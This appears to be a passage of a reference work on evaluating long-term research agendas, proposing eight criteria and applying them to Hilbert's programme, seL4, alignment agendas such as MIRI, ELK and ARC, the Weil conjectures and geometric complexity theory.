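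### Changing the odds

An early judgement can be useful even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose 10 out of 100 agendas will pay off, and that 8 of those 10 pass a check, but so do 36 of the other 90. Of the 44 that pass, about 18% will pay off, compared with about 4% of the 56 that fail. A funder who can afford 20 agendas should expect 2 successes if she picks at random from all 100, and about 3.6 if she picks at random from those that passed.

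She would still back far more failures than successes, and she would turn down two good agendas. Feyerabend was right that no such check can show that an agenda is finished. But if she added a second check of the same quality, whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 31% of the agendas she backed would pay off instead of 18%.

The same arithmetic helps a funder choose what to check next. If nine in ten sound agendas and nine in ten hopeless ones can show a steady flow of papers, counting papers doesn't change the odds that an agenda is sound. A better first check is a quick one that a sound agenda would usually pass and a hopeless one would usually fail, such as asking the researchers to write out how their solved subproblems would add up to the goal. If they can't do it yet, the funder knows which step to ask about again in six months.

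## Eight criteria and how they would have rated past agendas

A supporter and a critic can compare their ratings of an agenda only if they ask the same questions and agree on what the answers mean. The histories so far suggest eight questions.

| Question | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reductions:** would solving the subproblems solve the parent? | Someone has proved it, or an experiment or counterexample could refute it | Someone has written out an argument | People only hope so |
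| **Success test:** could an outsider tell when someone has solved each subproblem? | A critic would have to accept the result | Only for some subproblems, or the test can only show failure | The researchers decide for themselves |
| **Stopping point:** does the chain end in something people accept or can check? | The researchers name one for every branch | They name one for some branches | They name none |
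| **Easier steps:** is each subproblem easier than its parent in a stated respect? | Yes, and no deferred subproblem holds the main difficulty | Some are, or a deferred one may hold much of the difficulty | The difficulty has only moved |
| **Impossibility:** has anyone seriously tried to prove the goal unreachable? | Able people have spent real time on it | They have attacked some methods but not the goal | No |
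| **Closing rate:** do closed problems stay closed, and do they outpace necessary new ones? | Both | One of the two | Neither |
| **Outside use:** have people who don't share the goal used a result? | Yes, for purposes of their own | Only people close to the agenda have | No |
| **End date:** is there a date and a finding that would end the work? | Both | One of the two | Neither |

Some agendas are too young for every question to have an answer. The rater also has to keep the goal fixed, because researchers may have proved a reduction for a modest goal but only hope to reach a more ambitious one.

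### Six agendas, judged on what people knew then

These ratings are this reference's own, and a question mark means that the rating is doubtful.

| | Hilbert, 1928 | seL4 at its start | Updateless decision theory, about 2010 | MIRI, 2014 | ELK, December 2021 | ARC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reductions | Yes | Yes | No? | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Success test | Yes? | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
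| Stopping point | Yes | Yes? | No | No? | No? | Partly? |
| Easier steps | Partly? | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No? |
| Impossibility | No | Partly? | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Closing rate | Partly | Too early | Partly? | Too early | Too early | Partly |
| Outside use | No? | Too early | No | No | Too early | Partly? |
| End date | No | Partly? | No | No | No | Partly |

Hilbert never defined "finitary" in general, which counts against his success test, but even Weyl accepted that the proof Hilbert wanted would establish consistency. The rating for easier steps is doubtful because of Ackermann's remark about the last theorem. Tarski was discussing the programme's questions by 1928, though that isn't quite the same as using one of its results.

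The seL4 column is partly guesswork. The team published its list of assumptions in 2009, after finishing the proof, and the list may have been less clear at the start. Critics had argued that program verification in general couldn't work, but not that verifying one small kernel was impossible. The last rating assumes that the project had a fixed-term grant and no agreed result that would have made the team give up.

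An AI may well meet copies of itself, which is a reason to study updateless decision theory, but it doesn't show that a solution would make the AI safe. The theory handled both Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging, so someone rating the agenda in 2010 could reasonably have thought the list of puzzles was shrinking.

MIRI's comparison with Shannon's chess procedure indicates what sort of thing the agenda was looking for, but not how to recognise it. The ELK game would naturally stop at a proposal the breaker couldn't defeat, but there was no rule for how long she had to keep failing first.

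In August 2026 ARC planned to use its explanations of networks to predict their behaviour, and then to train them better. According to Christiano's *Returning to ARC*, ARC hadn't recently spent much time on the training step, because he expected the bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. Experiments can check the predictions, so work on them has a stopping point, unlike work on the score for good behaviour. Random networks are easier to explain than trained ones, but explaining every trained network looks harder than ELK did. Outsiders had used ARC's estimators mainly in ARC's own contest, and some of that use may have come after August.

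Updateless decision theory has the worst ratings, but four years later the same line of work led to FairBot. A funder who rejected it because of these ratings would have missed that result.

### The Weil conjectures

The eight questions came from cases like these six, so they need to be tested on other cases. One is a set of conjectures that the French mathematician André Weil published in 1949 about counting solutions to equations.

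The elliptic curve from the history of Fermat's last theorem, y² + y = x³ − x², has five points when only remainders after division by 2 matter. This arithmetic has two elements, 0 and 1, and extends to larger number systems with 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over those the curve has 5, 5 and 25 points. One formula gives all of these counts:

number of points over the system with 2ⁿ elements = 2ⁿ + 1 − (aⁿ + bⁿ), where a = −1 + i, b = −1 − i and i² = −1.

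Both a and b have size √2. For a system with q elements, the corresponding size is √q, so the count is within 2√q of q + 1. Mathematicians call this the Riemann hypothesis for the curve, because it is equivalent to a statement about the zeros of a function like Riemann's.

*The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields* (Milne, 2015) recounts how Weil announced a proof for all curves in 1940, based on rough calculations. To complete the argument, he had to rewrite the foundations of algebraic geometry.

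His 1949 conjectures extended the pattern to shapes of any dimension. Each shape should have a similar formula, made from numbers of sizes 1, √q, q, q√q and so on. The number of terms of each size should equal the corresponding Betti number, which roughly counts the holes of one dimension in the version of the shape drawn with complex numbers. The complex version of an elliptic curve is the surface of a doughnut, whose Betti numbers 1, 2 and 1 match the 1, the pair a and b, and the 2ⁿ in the formula above.

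Mathematicians came to believe that even proving such formulas exist would require a new theory of holes, called a cohomology theory, that worked for these number systems. In 1959 Bernard Dwork surprised them with a proof that didn't use one. Alexander Grothendieck, Michael Artin and others built the theory anyway in the early 1960s and called it étale cohomology. They used it to prove Dwork's result again, along with much else, but not to determine the sizes of the numbers.

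Around 1964 Enrico Bombieri and Grothendieck independently worked out what would be enough to prove Weil's conjecture about the sizes. Grothendieck's *standard conjectures* say, roughly, that shapes defined by equations behave in some ways like the smooth shapes of complex geometry. If they are true, so is the Riemann hypothesis for every shape Weil had in mind. Jean-Pierre Serre had already proved a version of the result for complex shapes, which gave good reason to expect this. In 1969 Grothendieck called proving the standard conjectures one of the two most urgent tasks in algebraic geometry.

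Pierre Deligne's proof, published in 1974, went round them. He used étale cohomology, but combined it with an idea that Robert Rankin had applied to modular forms in 1939. In the simplest case, a shape of dimension d, each number α that needs bounding satisfies

|α|²ᵐ ≤ qᵐᵈ⁺¹, and therefore |α| ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2m)), for every whole number m.

The exponent should be d/2. It is too large by ½ when m = 1 and by 1/100 when m = 50. Since m can be arbitrarily large, α can't be larger than q^(d/2). It can't be smaller either, because qᵈ/α also appears in the formula and has the same upper bound.

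Deligne later told the mathematician Timothy Gowers that it had been crucial to follow the theory of automorphic forms (which include modular forms) as well as algebraic geometry. Gowers asked whether knowing both was just good luck, and Deligne emphatically said yes.

The standard conjectures did much worse. Milne reports that by 2015 mathematicians had proved them only in a few special cases, and *Motivating Motives* (2023) still describes one of them as unproven. Someone drawing the tree in 1969 could easily have marked them as all-of, though they were one route among several. Dwork's proof had already shown that a tool mathematicians thought necessary might be unnecessary.

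### Geometric complexity theory

The *determinant* of a 2 × 2 table of numbers with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. Its *permanent* is ad + bc. Larger tables have similar formulas with many more terms, and the permanent adds every term, including those the determinant subtracts. Computers can find large determinants quickly, but nobody knows a fast method for permanents. In 1979 Leslie Valiant showed that computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions to problems like 3-SAT.

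One can turn a permanent into a determinant. For the 2 × 2 table, changing b to −b is enough. For an n × n table, a determinant of size 2ⁿ − 1 is enough, but that is far too large to be practical. Valiant conjectured that the size has to grow faster than any fixed power of n. This is close to his conjecture VP ≠ VNP, that no reasonably small sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. Researchers hoped that proving it would be a step towards settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

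In 2001 Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni proposed *geometric complexity theory*. They collected everything one can make from a determinant by changing its variables in simple ways, including anything these changes can approximate, and treated the collection as a geometric shape. They did the same for the permanent. If a small determinant could express the permanent, the second shape would lie inside the first, so they wanted to show that it doesn't.

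Their method is like checking whether a small Lego model could be part of a larger one, which is impossible if the small model has five red bricks and the larger one has three. The bricks are the basic pieces that the functions on each shape split into, sorted by their symmetries. If the permanent has more pieces of some type than the determinant, that type is a *multiplicity obstruction*. If the determinant has none, the type is also an *occurrence obstruction*, which should be easier to establish because it doesn't require an exact count.

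*Geometric Complexity Theory* (2013), an introduction for geometers, gave reasons for optimism based on the symmetries of the permanent and determinant, perhaps even about occurrence obstructions, which became the field's main focus. In *No occurrence obstructions in geometric complexity theory*, Bürgisser, Ikenmeyer and Panova (2016) proved that this approach can't work. For an m × m permanent and a determinant of size m²⁵ or more, every type of piece that occurs for the permanent also occurs for the determinant. Their proof uses almost nothing specific to the permanent, which suggests that occurrence obstructions were too crude to detect what makes the permanent hard.

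Multiplicity obstructions were still possible. In *On geometric complexity theory* (2019), Dörfler, Ikenmeyer and Panova found a smaller problem where these work and occurrence obstructions can't, but they expected multiplicity obstructions to be hard to find in the cases that would give strong new results.

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later the same day. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof uses "essentially no algebraic geometry". It shows that computing the permanent takes at least about 2^((log n)^(4/3)) steps, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. (It can take a while. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, it overtakes n¹⁰ only when n is above 2¹⁰⁰⁰.)

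In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) points out that the proof also answers the permanent-versus-determinant question that geometric complexity theory directly targeted. Neither post discusses whether it settles Mulmuley and Sohoni's stronger conjecture, which allows approximations. P versus NP is still open, and Fortnow couldn't say what the proof means for the programme's future.

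The programme's tools have other uses. The quantities it studies also matter in quantum information, according to *Plethysm is in #BQP* (2026), and *Recent Advances in Debordering Methods* (2025) lists connections with optimisation and several other fields. *Geometric Complexity Theory and Graph Isomorphism* (2026) uses multiplicity obstructions to tell graphs apart, and finds infinitely many pairs that occurrence obstructions can't distinguish.

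### Which questions separate the cases

These ratings take the Weil conjectures five years before Deligne published his proof, and geometric complexity theory three years before its main route closed.

| | Weil conjectures, 1969 | Geometric complexity theory, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Reductions | Yes | Yes |
| Success test | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping point | Yes | Yes |
| Easier steps | No | Partly |
| Impossibility | Partly | Partly |
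| Closing rate | Yes | Partly |
| Outside use | Yes? | Partly |
| End date | No | No |

The rating for outside use of the work on Weil's conjectures is doubtful because much of the evidence for it comes from later decades.

Hilbert's programme, seL4, the Weil conjectures and geometric complexity theory are the four agendas that get "yes" for reductions, success test and stopping point. All four got a definite answer, three of them within five years of the snapshot. The seL4 team and Deligne succeeded, but Gödel showed that Hilbert's main goal was impossible, and Bürgisser and colleagues ruled out the approach that most people in their field were following. A "yes" on all three criteria therefore seems to predict that an agenda will get an answer fairly soon, but not whether it will be the one its supporters want.

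Even that may be too generous, because the four agendas that got definite answers come from mathematics and software engineering, while the four that get no "yes" on these questions come from alignment. The questions may only separate mathematical agendas from others. The best evidence against this is that the only two problems on MIRI's list that are closed in principle are the ones for which researchers found an exact criterion.

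Closing rate and outside use correctly rate the Weil conjectures above geometric complexity theory. By 1969 mathematicians had proved three of Weil's five conjectures, and the proofs had held up. In geometric complexity theory, researchers knew hardly anything about the quantities that everything else depended on. Deligne also needed étale cohomology, whereas the 2026 proofs didn't need Mulmuley and Sohoni's tools.

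The question about easier steps rates past agendas least accurately. In 1969 all the remaining difficulty in Weil's conjectures lay in the standard conjectures, which were broader than the result they were meant to prove, so the rating is "no". ELK gets a "yes", although its later subproblems were harder. The question is still worth asking if it is repeated for each new layer of subproblems and covers every known route.

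Trying to prove impossibility would have been most valuable for Hilbert, whose programme gets a "no" on that criterion. In geometric complexity theory, people working in the field did try, which probably saved others years of looking for occurrence obstructions. End dates can't distinguish between the agendas because none of them gets a "yes", but they are meant to limit the time lost if an agenda turns out to be wrong.

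None of the questions covers whether the goal is worth reaching. Christiano, for instance, presents ARC's plan as a backup and guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI arrives. A donor who thinks the chance is 2% should value ARC's success much less, whatever the plan's ratings.

### Hindsight, small samples and gaming

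Knowing the outcomes makes it hard to rate fairly. One could give seL4 a "yes" for impossibility, since De Millo, Lipton, Perlis and Fetzer were able people who argued at length against verification. That question would then neatly separate seL4 from Hilbert's programme, which is a good reason to distrust the rating. A fairer trial would have people rate current agendas, publish the ratings, and compare them with the results several years later. Only ARC's column could serve as a forecast, and even it was filled in after the December counterexample became public.

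The sample is also tiny. If all eight questions were worthless and each agreed with a case's outcome as often as a coin toss would, there would still be about a 40% chance that at least one agreed with six or more of seven outcomes. Choosing which cases to include adds another way to get a misleading match. These eight are well documented, partly because they are famous, while agendas that failed quietly after two years seldom leave enough records to rate.

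If funding depended on the ratings, researchers would soon learn to raise them. They could split one result into ten small problems to improve their closing rate, or spend an afternoon trying to prove an impossibility result and call it a serious attempt. They could also set an end date for a finding that is almost certain to arrive by then. AI makes the first tactic much easier, because it can settle many small formal problems that nobody needed solved.

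A funder can make this harder by asking for evidence the researchers don't control. She could pay a critic to look for an impossibility proof, or ask someone outside the field what they used a result for. She should also check that solving the precise problems would still lead to the original goal.

### Agendas too young to rate

Grothendieck had the idea for étale cohomology in 1958, but for several years he didn't see how to start, and he had other work to do. When Grothendieck came to Harvard in 1961, Artin asked if he could think about it, and soon proved the first theorem. Someone judging the idea in 1960 would have seen two years without results, though it became one of the most important tools in algebraic geometry.

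Closing rate and outside use can't be judged fairly at that stage. But on the first day researchers can offer a success test, an end date, and a way in which their first subproblem is easier than the original problem, because these depend mostly on their own choices. Reductions can come a little later. Frey's argument about Fermat's last theorem would have rated "partly" for reductions in 1985 and "yes" after Ribet's proof the following year.

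For a young agenda, the change between two ratings is therefore more informative than either rating. A funder could support it for a year and ask the researchers at the start which weak ratings should have improved by then. If they can't name one, she can keep the grant small until they can.
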